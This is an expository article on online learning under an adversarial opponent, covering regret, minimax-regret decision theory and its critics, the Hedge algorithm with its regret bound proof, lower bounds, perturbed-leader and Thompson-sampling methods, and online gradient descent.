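# Learning against an opponent who maximises the agent's regret: online learning, worst-case guarantees and safety

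## The repeated game and the definition of regret

Online learning is the branch of machine learning and game theory that studies an agent who acts repeatedly and receives information one round at a time. Unlike statistical learning theory, it does not assume that the data come from a fixed, unknown distribution. In its strictest form, an opponent sets the payoff of every action in every round, and may do so solely to make the agent's choices look poor in hindsight. The usual measure of this is regret, which is how much more the agent would have earned by playing the best fixed action in every round. The main results of the field are upper bounds on regret that hold whatever the opponent does.

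Researchers use such bounds to analyse problems such as click prediction and network routing. The bounds also look attractive for AI safety, where nobody can say in advance which objectives a system will end up with, so a guarantee that needs no forecast would be useful. How useful it would be depends on how the repeated game and regret are defined.

### One round of the game

The agent has N actions to choose from. A round goes as follows.

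1. The agent picks a mixture, that is, a probability for each of the N actions.
2. The opponent sets a payoff between 0 and 1 for every action.
3. The agent draws one action from its mixture and receives that action's payoff.
4. The agent gets feedback. With full feedback it sees what all N actions paid; with bandit feedback it sees only the payoff of the action it took.

The two sides play T rounds, where T is called the horizon. The opponent may know a good deal about the agent, but in the basic game it sets the payoffs in step 2 without seeing the draw in step 3. Feedback can also take less usual forms than the two above. In his foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi mentions the spam filter, which gets corrections from users only on the messages it let through to the inbox.

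Total payoff is a poor measure of the agent's performance, because an opponent who sets every payoff to 0 leaves even a perfect agent with nothing. Orabona motivates the standard measure, regret, with a guessing game. In each round the opponent picks a number between 0 and 1, the agent guesses it, and the agent's loss is the squared distance between the two. Suppose first that the numbers come from a fixed distribution with variance σ². A player who knew the distribution would guess its mean every time and still have an expected total loss of σ²T over T rounds, so it is fair to count only the agent's loss beyond that. This excess is the agent's expected total loss minus that of the best single guess. Regret keeps this comparison with the best single guess but drops the distribution and lets the numbers be arbitrary.

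### Regret over T rounds

Write g(i, t) for the payoff that the opponent gave action i in round t, and a(t) for the action that the agent drew. After T rounds the agent's regret is

R(T) = [max over i of Σ g(i, t)] − Σ g(a(t), t),

where both sums run over t = 1, …, T. The first term belongs to the comparator, the alternative behaviour against which one measures the agent. Here the comparator is the best single action in hindsight, with the payoffs held exactly as they occurred.

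An agent is no-regret if R(T) grows more slowly than T against every opponent, so that regret per round goes to zero or below. A regret of √T meets this standard. Over 10,000 rounds it comes to 100, or 0.01 points per round. Some rules achieve regret of this order, and in the guessing game the agent can do better by guessing the average of all past numbers, which keeps its regret below 4 + 4 ln T.

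The minimax regret of the game is the smallest worst-case expected regret that any strategy of the agent can achieve, where the worst case is the opponent that maximises that strategy's expected regret. In *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach to Repeated Games with Vector Losses*, Kamble, Loiseau and Walrand (2016) list only a handful of cases in which it has been found exactly, and they compute approximations for games in which later rounds count for less.

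Regret compares the agent with the best fixed action, so an agent that earns nothing has no regret if every fixed action would also have earned nothing. Regret can be negative, since an agent that switches actions at the right moments may beat every fixed one.

### Maximising regret and minimising payoff

One might think that an opponent who maximises regret is just an opponent who wants the agent to do badly. It is not, and a game of one round is enough to show why. Let the opponent choose between two states. Action A pays 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 2, while action B pays 1 in both. (These payoffs leave the range from 0 to 1 for the sake of round numbers.)

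| | State 1 | State 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of A | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Payoff of B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret of A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Regret of B | 0 | 9 | 9 |

An opponent who wants the agent to earn as little as possible always plays state 1, because that cuts A's payoff from 10 to 0 and does not raise B's. The agent therefore plays B and earns 1. B is also the maximin choice, meaning the action whose worst possible payoff is highest.

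Now suppose the opponent maximises regret and the agent plays A with probability p. In state 1, B is the better action and playing A earns 1 less, so the agent's expected regret is p. In state 2, A is better and playing B earns 9 less, so the expected regret is 9(1 − p). The opponent picks the state with the larger expected regret, so the agent does best by making the two equal. Setting p = 9(1 − p) gives p = 0.9, with an expected regret of 0.9 in either state.

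The opponent can make the same calculation. If it plays state 2 with probability q, the agent's expected regret is 1 − q from playing A and 9q from playing B. The agent will pick whichever is smaller, so the opponent maximises the smaller regret by setting 1 − q = 9q, which gives q = 0.1 and again an expected regret of 0.9. Neither can improve on this, because the agent can keep expected regret at or below 0.9 and the opponent can keep it at or above 0.9.

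The opponent sometimes plays state 2, even though an agent who mostly plays A collects 10 there, because otherwise the agent could play B every time and have no regret. If the opponent always played state 2, the agent could avoid regret by always playing A. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, write each opponent's payoff as c minus the agent's expected payoff. For the opponent who minimises the agent's payoff, c is zero. For the one who maximises regret, c is the best payoff available in the state it chose, so it gains from a state with a high best payoff only to the extent that the agent's expected payoff falls short of it.

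At q = 0.1 both actions have an expected payoff of 1. Someone who could see the state before acting would expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. The difference of 0.9 is the agent's regret from not knowing the state, and this opponent has chosen the value of q that makes it largest.

The regret calculation changes over many rounds because the comparator must now play the same action in every round. Suppose there are ten rounds, nine in state 1 and one in state 2. Playing A throughout earns 10, and so does playing B throughout. An agent who plays A with probability 0.9 in each round also expects 10, so it does as well as either. A clairvoyant who chose the right action in every round would earn 19, which no agent can guarantee to match. Nearly all the guarantees in online learning depend on comparing the agent with the best single action overall rather than the best action in each round.

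Expected regret also depends on how one chooses the comparator. Against the opponent's coin with q = 0.1, neither fixed action has a higher expected payoff than the agent, so regret is 0 if the comparator is the action with the highest expected payoff. If the comparator is the action that turned out best, regret is 0.9. Kamble and colleagues call the first quantity pseudo-regret. The two are equal when the opponent fixes its whole sequence in advance without randomising, and otherwise pseudo-regret can be smaller. For a game with two experts (options that the agent may follow) and a discount of one tenth per round, Kamble and colleagues find an optimal regret of at most 0.934 against the expert with the lowest expected loss. If one instead treats the discount as a one-in-ten chance that the game stops after each round, and compares the agent with the expert that did best before it stopped,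 the optimum is about 1.147.

### From Savage to Hannan and Cover

The idea of regret is older than machine learning. In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald published a theory of statistical decisions built on zero-sum games, in which a decision-maker guards against the worst state of the world. Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's book in 1951, proposed measuring how far each action falls short of the best action in each state, and choosing the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. According to Orabona's historical notes, Savage called the shortfall "loss", and the name "regret" seems to come from John Milnor. Savage disliked that name as "charged with emotion". He also claimed little originality, because Wald had assumed that the best action in every state has a utility of 0. Under that assumption, the action with the smallest worst-case shortfall is also the one with the highest worst-case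 payoff.

In 1957 James Hannan designed a randomised rule for repeated play of a game with a fixed payoff matrix, and showed that its expected regret per round tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. The agent has no such guarantee in Savage's single decision, as the 0.9 above shows. In the 1960s Thomas Cover found the exactly optimal rule, over any finite number of rounds, for following one of two experts, each of whom is either right or wrong in each round.

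In *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Manski (2019) compares Savage's rule with two competing rules. Let w(c, s) be the payoff of action c in state s.

- Maximin: choose c to maximise [min over s of w(c, s)].
- Expected payoff under a prior: choose c to maximise the average of w(c, s), with the prior's probabilities as weights.
- Minimax regret: choose c to minimise {max over s of [max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)]}.

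In the game with A and B, the maximin choice is B. An agent with a single prior plays A if it thinks the probability of state 2 is above one in ten, and B if it thinks the probability is lower. Such an agent makes the same choice whether it maximises expected payoff or minimises expected regret, because its action does not affect the clairvoyant's payoff, as Lim and Park note. Regret is a distinct standard only for an agent without a single prior.

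The standard objection to maximin for an agent without a prior is that it can make data irrelevant. If a planner has run a medical trial but cannot rule out that both treatments fail for everyone, the worst case is the same under every rule, so maximin gives the planner no reason to use the trial results. Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" for this reason. Under minimax regret, the state in which everything fails adds no regret, since no choice could have done better there. Manski finds that when the trial has equal numbers in each arm, the minimax-regret rule comes close to choosing whichever treatment did better. Regret seems to measure what a planner cares about, though it does so by leaving out how bad outcomes are in absolute terms.

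### Chernoff's objection

Herman Chernoff raised the best-known objection to minimax regret in 1954, and adding one action to the example illustrates it. Suppose the agent cannot randomise between actions. A's largest regret is 1 and B's is 9, so the agent takes A. Suppose the agent is then also offered action C, which pays 10 in state 1 and −5 in state 2. This raises the best payoff in state 1 from 1 to 10, so every regret in that state must be recalculated.

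| | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The agent now chooses B. Adding C has reversed its choice between A and B, even though it does not choose C and the payoffs of A and B have not changed. This violates the principle that decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The rule has the same problem when the agent can mix actions, although the example with C no longer shows it. The agent would play A with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4, so C is not irrelevant. Suppose instead that C is replaced by D, which pays 2 in state 1 and −20 in state 2. The agent gives D zero probability, yet adding D lowers the probability of A from 0.9 to 0.8.

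A fixed ranking of actions therefore cannot describe such an agent. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which a player is indifferent between three of her four actions, but strictly prefers one of them to another when the third is removed. Theorists have to record separately what she would choose from each set of available actions.

Some take this as grounds for rejecting the rule. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of decision criteria, rejects it based on four axioms by Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz. The first axiom says that when a menu shrinks but keeps some of the options the agent picked from it, the agent must now pick exactly those options. The agent above violates this axiom, because it picks B from A, B and C, but A from A and B. But an agent has to ignore a lot of information to satisfy all four axioms. Arrow and Hurwicz showed that,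 under some regularity assumptions, such an agent can consider only the best and worst consequences of each action. It must therefore treat an action that pays 10 in ninety-nine states and 0 in one the same as an action that pays 0 in ninety-nine states and 10 in one.

Others deny that the breach matters. Manski observes that Chernoff offered no argument beyond his own sense of what is reasonable. Amartya Sen held that one can judge such axioms only in the context of the decision. Manski's test is whether breaking the axiom reduces the agent's welfare, and he points out that a unique minimax-regret choice is never dominated, meaning that no other option does at least as well in every state and better in some. This is true, but it doesn't answer Chernoff's stronger complaint that someone could steer the agent by adding options it will never take, because they could steer it from one undominated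 action to another.

### Axioms for minimax regret

The axiomatic defence addresses the worry more directly. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, brought several earlier systems of axioms into one setting and treated failures of independence as the behavioural sign of ambiguity, which means not knowing the odds. On this reading, the agent's sensitivity to C reflects what it knows and need not be an error in its reasoning.

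*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes eight axioms by Stoye that leave minimax regret as the only possible rule. Two of them replace full independence by limiting how a new option can affect the decision. If each option yields the same payoff in every state, a new option cannot change the decision unless the agent selects it. The same holds for a new option that, in each state, some existing option already matches or beats. Neither condition applies to C, because it yields more than A and B in state 1, and so does D. The axioms thus permit the influence that Chernoff disliked only when a new option raises the best payoff available in at least one state.

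Independence, another of Stoye's conditions that Lim and Park include in their list, counts against maximin. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent's choice between A and B takes effect. If it lands heads, the agent instead gets a prize that pays 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, whatever it chose. The choice matters only on tails, so the coin should not change it. Under minimax regret it doesn't, because the coin halves every regret. Under maximin the agent switches from B to A, because with the coin A pays 5 on average in both states, while B pays 5.5 in state 1 and only 0.5 in state 2. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) explains that maximin satisfies independence only in a weakened form, where the prize is the same in every state.

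Each rule violates a principle that seems reasonable, so one has to decide which violation is easier to accept. Stoye (2011), in a separate article in *Theory and Decision*, derives the common criteria from one framework, which makes them easier to compare but doesn't settle which to use. Chernoff's point is still a practical warning in the repeated game. Whoever decides which actions the comparator may use also decides what counts as regret, and adding an action that the agent would be foolish to take can still change how it plays.

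### Second thoughts after the data arrive

A newer objection is that an agent that minimises worst-case regret settles on a plan before it sees any data. Lim and Park find cases in which a reasonable person, having seen the data, plausibly would no longer want to follow the plan.

In one example, from an experiment in Saudi Arabia, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues told some married men how many other men support women's work outside the home, then offered every participant a choice between a cash bonus and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 informed men signed up, against 1 of the 16 others, a difference that is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. A policymaker who follows the exact minimax-regret rule must still withhold the information. The rule amounts to scoring each group by sign-ups minus refusals, which gives −16 for the informed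 men and −14 for the rest. The informed men score lower because there are more of them, and this problem does not arise when the groups are the same size.

Lim and Park count 18 subgroups in which the rule withholds information that a conventional test favours. The test favours it at the 5% level in two of these subgroups and only at the 10% level in the other 16. The subgroups overlap and come from a deliberate search for disagreements, so they show that the problem can arise with real data but are weak evidence of how often it does.

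The two economists also prove that the odd advice arises because the rule's action is the best one for somebody who started from the opponent's worst-case distribution (q = 0.1 in the earlier game) and updated it on the data. That distribution is the one that makes the decision hardest, and nobody need believe in it. As a remedy, they propose that the agent form a belief about which data it will see, and reason about worst cases only after seeing the data. An agent with no basis for such a forecast cannot use this remedy.

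### The price of robustness

In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) calculate how much an agent loses by preparing for an opponent who may not be there, when the agent learns from a source of unknown quality. The truth is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The agent sees n signals, each correct with a probability π between ½ (pure noise) and 1 (perfect), and then states a probability that the truth is 1. The comparator is an oracle that sees the same signals and also knows π. In the simplest version, regret is the expected squared distance between the agent's stated probability and the oracle's.

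Using regret instead of maximin changes how the opponent chooses the signals. An opponent who wanted to minimise the agent's payoff would make the signals pure noise, and the agent would ignore them. An opponent who maximises regret has to make the source good some of the time, for the same reason that it had to play state 2 in the game with A and B.

The case of a single signal can be solved by hand. Let a be the probability the agent assigns to 1 after a signal in favour of 1. If the source is perfect, the oracle's probability is 1 and the regret is (1 − a)². If the source is noise, the oracle's probability is ½ and the regret is (a − ½)². A source of intermediate quality gives less regret than the larger of these two values. The worst-case regret is therefore smallest where the two are equal, at a = ¾, and its value there is 1/16. By symmetry, the agent's probability after the opposite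 signal is ¼. The opponent's optimal strategy is to choose noise or a perfect source with equal probability, which makes these probabilities the agent's best response.

With more signals, a perfectly accurate source becomes a poor choice for the opponent, because a long run of agreeing signals would reveal it. From three signals on, the opponent mixes noise with a decent source. This is proved for three signals and supported by numerical evidence and limiting arguments for more. As the number of signals n grows, the decent source's edge over a coin flip shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, just fast enough to cancel the benefit of the extra data. The agent's regret therefore stays above zero however many signals it sees.

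A real source does not get worse as someone collects more data from it. Che and colleagues show that if π is fixed and even slightly above ½, the cautious agent eventually learns the truth, but slowly. Its error falls like e^(−C√n) for some constant C, whereas the oracle's falls exponentially in n. To square a small error, say from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, the oracle needs about twice as much data and the cautious agent about four times as much. In large samples, the cautious agent also always treats the evidence as weaker than it is.

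This is consistent with Hannan's result, in which the agent's regret per round does go to zero. Hannan measures regret against one fixed action, and the payoffs of past rounds show how well each action has done. Here regret is measured against an oracle that knows the quality of the source, and an opponent who adjusts that quality to the sample size can keep the agent from ever learning it.

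## Prediction with expert advice

Hannan showed that an agent can bring its regret per round down to zero in the long run. That leaves open how much regret remains after a given number of rounds. The simplest setting with a precise answer is prediction with expert advice, the repeated game with full feedback where each action is to follow the advice of one of N experts.

An expert can be anything that produces a recommendation, and the agent does not need to know how it works. The standard book on the subject, *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006), allows for black boxes with private sources of information, and for statistical models that are each right about a different state of nature. Orabona suggests a set of learning algorithms from which the agent would like to pick the best.

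### Why the agent has to randomise

An obvious rule, following whichever expert has earned the most so far, can do far worse than every expert. Suppose two experts earn ½ and 0 in round 1, 0 and 1 in round 2, 1 and 0 in round 3, and keep alternating. From round 2 onwards, the expert in the lead at the start of each round earns nothing in that round. The agent therefore finishes with at most ½, while each expert earns about T/2.

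No other deterministic rule does better in the worst case. As Orabona shows, an opponent who knows the rule can work out which of the two experts the agent will follow in each round, and give that expert a payoff of 0 and the other a payoff of 1. The agent then earns nothing over T rounds. The two experts together earn T, so one of them earns at least T/2 and the agent's regret is at least that much. The agent can avoid this only by randomising, and only if the opponent sets the payoffs without seeing the random draw.

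A deterministic rule is enough in one easy case, which Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use to open their book. The agent has to predict yes or no in each round, and it knows that one of the N experts is never wrong, but not which one. It goes with the majority of the experts who have made no mistake so far. Whenever the agent is wrong, at least half of those experts were wrong too and drop out. The perfect expert never drops out, so the agent makes at most log₂ N mistakes, however long the game lasts. That means at most 3 mistakes with 10 experts and 9 with 1,000.

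If no expert is perfect, this rule would soon eliminate them all. The natural fix is to reduce an expert's influence after a mistake instead of removing the expert.

### Hedge

The best-known rule of this kind is Hedge, also called multiplicative weights or exponential weights. Gofer and Gilboa (2020), in *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback*, credit it to Vovk (1990), Littlestone and Warmuth (1994), and Freund and Schapire (1997). Hedge has one parameter, the learning rate η, a positive number that the agent chooses in advance.

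1. Every expert starts with a weight of 1.
2. In each round the agent divides every weight by the sum of all the weights. The results are its mixture.
3. The agent draws an expert from this mixture and follows it.
4. Once it has seen the payoffs, the agent multiplies the weight of each expert i by exp(η × g(i, t)), where g(i, t) is what expert i earned in that round.

An expert's weight is therefore exp(η × its total past payoff). If η is close to zero, the agent hardly learns and keeps choosing almost at random. If η is very large, nearly all the weight goes to the leader, so the agent in effect follows the rule that failed above.

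A simple example has two experts and η = ln 2, about 0.69, so each point doubles the weight of the expert that earns it. Expert 1 earns the point in rounds 1 and 2, and expert 2 earns it in round 3.

| Round | Weights before | Mixture | Payoffs | Agent's expected payoff | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 2 and 1 |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1 and 0 | 0.67 | 4 and 1 |
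| 3 | 4 and 1 | 4/5 and 1/5 | 0 and 1 | 0.20 | 4 and 2 |

The agent's expected total is 1.37 points. Expert 1 earns 2, so the expected regret is 0.63. The agent falls 0.83 behind expert 1 in the first two rounds, while it is still learning to favour that expert. In round 3 its expected score is only 0.20, because it now favours expert 1 and expert 2 earns the point. Its regret still falls, because expert 1 earns nothing in that round. An opponent can always arrange such surprises, but their effect is limited because the leading expert, the benchmark for regret, also earns nothing.

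### Proof of the bound

The proof tracks W, the sum of all the weights, from the first round to the last. Let G be the total payoff of the best expert and M the agent's expected total payoff.

W starts at N and ends no lower than exp(ηG), because the best expert's weight alone is that large. In the example, W goes from 2 to 3, then to 5, then to 6, and expert 1 accounts for 4 of the final 6.

Next, consider how much W can grow in one round. Its growth factor in round t is

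Σ p(i, t) × exp(η × g(i, t)),

where p(i, t) is the probability of expert i in the agent's mixture and the sum runs over the experts. This is the average of exp(η × payoff) for an agent that draws from the mixture. Hoeffding's lemma, from 1963, limits such averages. If a random quantity X lies between 0 and 1 and has mean m, the average of exp(ηX) is at most exp(ηm + η²/8). (The eighth comes from the fact that a quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most ¼, which enters the calculation multiplied by η²/2.) Here m is the agent's own expected payoff in the round, so W can grow quickly only in rounds in which the agent itself expects to earn a lot.

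Multiplying the growth factors of all T rounds gives

exp(ηG) ≤ W at the end ≤ N × exp(ηM + η²T/8).

Taking logarithms and dividing by η leaves

G − M ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The left side is the agent's expected regret. On the right, the first term is the price of starting out ignorant, and it falls as η rises. The second is the price of overreacting to single rounds, and it rises with η. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at η = √(8 ln N / T), and there the bound becomes

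expected regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, the best learning rate η is about 0.043. Each term of the bound is then about 54, so the expected regret is at most about 107, or 0.011 per round. A learning rate ten times too high or too low raises the bound to about 542.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes nothing about the payoffs except their range. They may come from a random process, follow a fixed pattern, or be set by an opponent who has studied the agent. The opponent may even respond to the agent's earlier draws, because Hoeffding's lemma applies in each round to whatever payoffs the opponent picks. Regret is harder to interpret, however, when the opponent responds in this way.

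The proof requires rewards to lie within a bounded range. Suppose an opponent could set rewards of any size, and in the last round gave a reward of a million to one of two experts, chosen by a coin toss. The agent would miss that reward half the time, whatever it had learned before. The relevant range is the gap between the best and the worst expert within each round. Gofer and Gilboa give a bound in which the sum of the squared gaps replaces T, so rounds in which all experts receive the same reward add nothing to the bound.

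Some researchers replace the fixed range with weaker conditions that allow rare but very large losses. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (2026) derives a lower bound for this setting from a case in which the best expert never suffers a loss and every other expert suffers one only occasionally. The agent can rule out an expert after one loss, but it learns nothing about which expert is best from a round without losses. It may therefore take a long time to identify the best expert, and each loss it suffers meanwhile can be large.

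The agent has to know T to set η at its best value. If it doesn't, it can guess a horizon, double it and restart each time the horizon is reached, and accept a bound about 3.4 times as large. The bound also covers only expected regret, and unlucky draws can make the actual regret higher. According to Gofer and Gilboa, regret is of order √(T ln(N/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example with 10 experts, unlucky draws add at most about 152 to the bound of 107 in 99 cases out of 100, so luck can matter more in a single run than the expected regret that the theorem bounds.

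### Fair coins and the lower bound

No agent can do much better than Hedge when T and N are large. To prove this, it is enough to consider an opponent who, in every round, tosses a separate fair coin for each expert and assigns that expert a payoff of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Past payoffs then carry no information about future ones, so the agent's expected payoff is ½ per round and T/2 in total, whatever it does.

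Each expert also expects T/2, but the comparator is the expert who turned out best. An expert's total typically strays from T/2 by about √T/2, its standard deviation. Among N such totals, the largest exceeds T/2 by about √(2 ln N) standard deviations when N is large, which comes to

(√T/2) × √(2 ln N) = √(T ln N / 2).

This is the agent's average regret over all the ways the coins could fall. At least one sequence of payoffs must cause at least that much regret, so an opponent could choose that sequence in advance and use no randomness. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives this argument and concludes that Hedge is minimax optimal in the limit.

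Hedge's bound has the optimal constant only in the limit, and for small N it can be well above the minimax regret. With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, the luckiest expert beats T/2 by about 77 on average and Hedge's bound is 107, so the minimax regret lies between the two. With 1,000 experts the two figures are 162 and 186. Orabona and Pal (2015) prove an explicit lower bound for finite T and N in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret*. Their bound has the right constant in the limit, but it is loose for small problems and negative with fewer than about 27,000 experts. For two experts, Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014) show in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* that the minimax regret is about √(T/(2π)), which is 40 over 10,000 rounds, compared with Hedge's bound of 59.

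All the agent's regret in this game comes from comparing it with whichever expert turned out to be luckiest. None of the experts has any skill, and an observer who knew about the coins would not criticise any choice the agent made. In other games, the same amount of regret could mean that the agent was slow to recognise a good expert. The total alone does not show which of these happened.

### A guarantee relative to the list

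Hedge promises the agent nearly as much as the best expert on the list earns, which may be very little.

Suppose ten experts predict yes or no over 10,000 rounds, the outcomes are fixed in advance, and each expert is right 3,000 times. Hedge guarantees the agent at least 2,893 correct predictions in expectation, far fewer than the 5,000 it could expect from tossing a coin. If we add ten more experts, each predicting the opposite of one of the originals, the new experts are each right 7,000 times. The bound on regret rises from 107 to 122, so the agent can now expect at least 6,878 correct predictions. This improvement comes entirely from the added experts, since the opponent is the same and the learning rule differs only in its slightly higher η.

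The bound grows slowly as experts are added because it depends on the logarithm of N. Going from a thousand experts to a million raises it by a factor of √2. The agent can also favour some experts from the start by giving them larger initial weights. The same proof then works with ln(1/w) in place of ln N, where w is the best expert's share of the initial weight. *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2018) uses this version to combine many copies of one learning algorithm, each with a different step size, into an agent that does nearly as well as the best copy.

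In principle, one can keep adding experts until ln N becomes comparable to T, at which point the bound is too large to be useful. There would be an expert for every possible sequence of predictions, and one of them would be right by accident. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi stress that whether the agent can keep regret small depends largely on the size and structure of the class of experts. Whoever draws up the list has to put some knowledge into it that Hedge cannot supply. In practice, computation is often the tighter limit, because the agent has to update a weight for every expert in every round.

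### Following a perturbed leader

Follow-the-perturbed-leader, a method based on Hannan's rule of 1957, can avoid storing all these weights. The agent adds a random number to each expert's past payoff and then follows the expert with the highest total. According to *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), Hannan's rule was the first use of perturbation in decision making.

The noise fixes the rule of following the leader. In the alternating example, the two experts are never more than one point apart, so every payoff changes the leader. If the agent adds noise with a spread of about √T, a payoff changes its choice only about once in √T rounds. Over T rounds, these changes add about √T to its regret, and choosing by noisy totals adds about √T more. More noise would reduce the first amount and increase the second, much as a lower η does in Hedge. If the agent draws the noise from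 a Gumbel distribution scaled by 1/η, it follows each expert with exactly the probability that Hedge would give it.

Other kinds of noise work. *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader* uses exponentially distributed noise. The paper shows that against an oblivious opponent, the agent's expected result is the same whether it draws the noise once at the start or afresh in every round. *Prediction by Random-Walk Perturbation* (2013) adds a random walk to each expert's total.

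Route planning illustrates the advantage. A driver who crosses a grid of 10 by 10 blocks without turning back has 184,756 routes to choose from, and a direct version of Hedge keeps a weight for each one. Follow the perturbed leader can instead add noise to the recorded delay on each of the grid's 220 street segments and run an ordinary shortest-path program on the result. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* shows that one such optimisation per round is enough for near-optimal expected regret if payoffs add up over the components of a choice, as delays do here.

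### Bayesian versions

Hedge closely resembles Bayes's rule, since both multiply weights by a factor that reflects recent performance and then rescale them. They coincide if η is 1 and an expert's payoff is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. They generally differ because the learning rate makes the agent trust the data less than a Bayesian would, as Terenin and Negrea (2025) point out in *An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning*. With η = 0.043, an expert who is ten points ahead of another gets only about one and a half times the other's weight.

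Terenin and Negrea build a fully Bayesian agent whose prior is about what the opponent will do, rather than which expert is best. In each round the agent does the following.

1. It simulates the payoffs of all remaining rounds, using its prior and what it has seen so far.
2. It adds these imagined payoffs to what each expert has really earned.
3. It follows the expert with the highest total.

The agent thus follows each expert with the probability it assigns to that expert finishing first. Statisticians call this Thompson sampling. It is also a form of follow-the-perturbed-leader in which the imagined future is the noise, which therefore shrinks as the game nears its end. Gravin and colleagues had already found that the exactly optimal rules for two and three experts have this form.

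The agent still needs a prior, and Terenin and Negrea base it on the coin-tossing opponent from the lower bound. Against that opponent every expert has the same expected payoff, so all agents have the same expected regret, and for large T and N no opponent can force more regret on an optimal agent. Their prior replaces the coins with normally distributed payoffs of variance σ². They split the agent's regret into the amount expected under the prior and an excess that arises because the actual opponent behaves differently. If the actual payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the first part is at most σ√(2T ln N) and the second at most (2/σ)√(2T ln N), whatever the actual opponent does.

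With the best choice of σ, the two parts add up to 4√(T ln N). (Terenin and Negrea state a total of 2√(T ln N), which does not follow from the two parts as they give them.) For payoffs between 0 and 1, the sum is half as large, or about 303 with 10 experts and 10,000 rounds. This bound grows at the same rate as the one for Hedge but is nearly three times as large.

The approach is more useful when there are too many experts to list, such as an infinite set with one expert for every number between 0 and 1. Terenin and Negrea apply it to this set, with an opponent whose payoffs for any two experts can differ by at most λ times the distance between them. They prove that if the payoffs are also bounded, regret grows no faster than √(T ln(1 + λ)), which depends on λ instead of the number of experts.

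Like the worst-case distribution that Lim and Park identified, the prior in this method is not a forecast, so their worry about odd advice after the data arrive applies here too. Terenin and Negrea's guarantee does not remove this worry, because it limits total regret over T rounds without showing that the choice in any one round is sensible given what the agent has seen.

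## Online convex optimisation

Hedge chooses from a finite list of experts, but many decisions, such as how much of a budget to spend, have a continuum of options. Online convex optimisation extends the repeated game to these decisions. The agent picks a point before the opponent reveals the function that scores it, so the game is a literal model of an agent that does not know its objective until it has acted.

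### The game with a continuum of options

In each round, the agent chooses a point from a convex set, which is a set that contains the line segment between any two of its points.

1. The agent picks a point xₜ.
2. The opponent reveals a loss function fₜ, which assigns a loss to every point in the set.
3. The agent pays fₜ(xₜ).

Regret is the agent's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed point. The loss functions must be convex, which means that a straight line between two points on the graph never runs below the graph. A bowl and a tilted plane are convex, but a landscape with two valleys is not. The opponent may choose any convex function, and it may even see the agent's point xₜ first, since the agent does not randomise.

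Orabona gives the example of predicting a share's opening price as a weighted sum of its opening prices on the past d days. The agent chooses a point, which here is the list of d weights, and its loss grows with the gap between the prediction and the true price. An agent with low regret predicts nearly as well as the best fixed weights would have done, even if an adversary chooses the prices to make it predict badly.

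### Online gradient descent

The standard rule goes back to a 2003 paper by Martin Zinkevich. After each round, the agent takes a small step in the direction in which the latest loss function falls fastest. If the step leads out of the set, the agent moves to the nearest point inside it. In symbols,

xₜ₊₁ = the point of the set nearest to xₜ − ηsₜ,

where sₜ is the gradient of fₜ at xₜ (its slope in every direction) and η is again a learning rate. The bound on regret depends on the diameter D, which is the greatest distance between two points of the set, and on G, the steepest slope that the opponent may use.

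The proof follows the squared distance between the agent and a fixed comparator u. Before any correction for leaving the set, one step changes it to

|xₜ − ηsₜ − u|² = |xₜ − u|² − 2η sₜ·(xₜ − u) + η²|sₜ|².

Moving to the nearest point of a convex set never takes the agent further from a point inside the set, so |xₜ₊₁ − u|² is at most the right-hand side. Rearranging gives

sₜ·(xₜ − u) ≤ (|xₜ − u|² − |xₜ₊₁ − u|²)/(2η) + η|sₜ|²/2.

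The convexity of the losses enters at the next step. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so fₜ(u) ≥ fₜ(xₜ) + sₜ·(u − xₜ). It follows that the agent's regret in the round, fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(u), is at most sₜ·(xₜ − u), which the previous line has already bounded. When we add up all T rounds, the distances cancel except for the first and the last, and what remains is

regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

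The cancelling distances explain why the opponent cannot keep making the agent do much worse than u. Each time this happens, the agent's next step brings it closer to u, and it starts at most a distance D away. The term ηG²T/2 arises because the agent chooses each point before seeing the loss. Orabona points out that this term would vanish if the agent could see the loss first.

The two terms are equal at η = D/(G√T), where the bound becomes

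regret ≤ DG√T.

If the agent chooses points in the interval from −1 to 1 and the losses have slopes of at most 1, then D = 2 and G = 1. Over 10,000 rounds the best step size η is 0.02, which makes each term of the regret bound 100 and the total 200, or 0.02 per round. An agent that starts in the middle of the interval is at most 1 away from the comparator, so with η = 0.01 its bound is 100.

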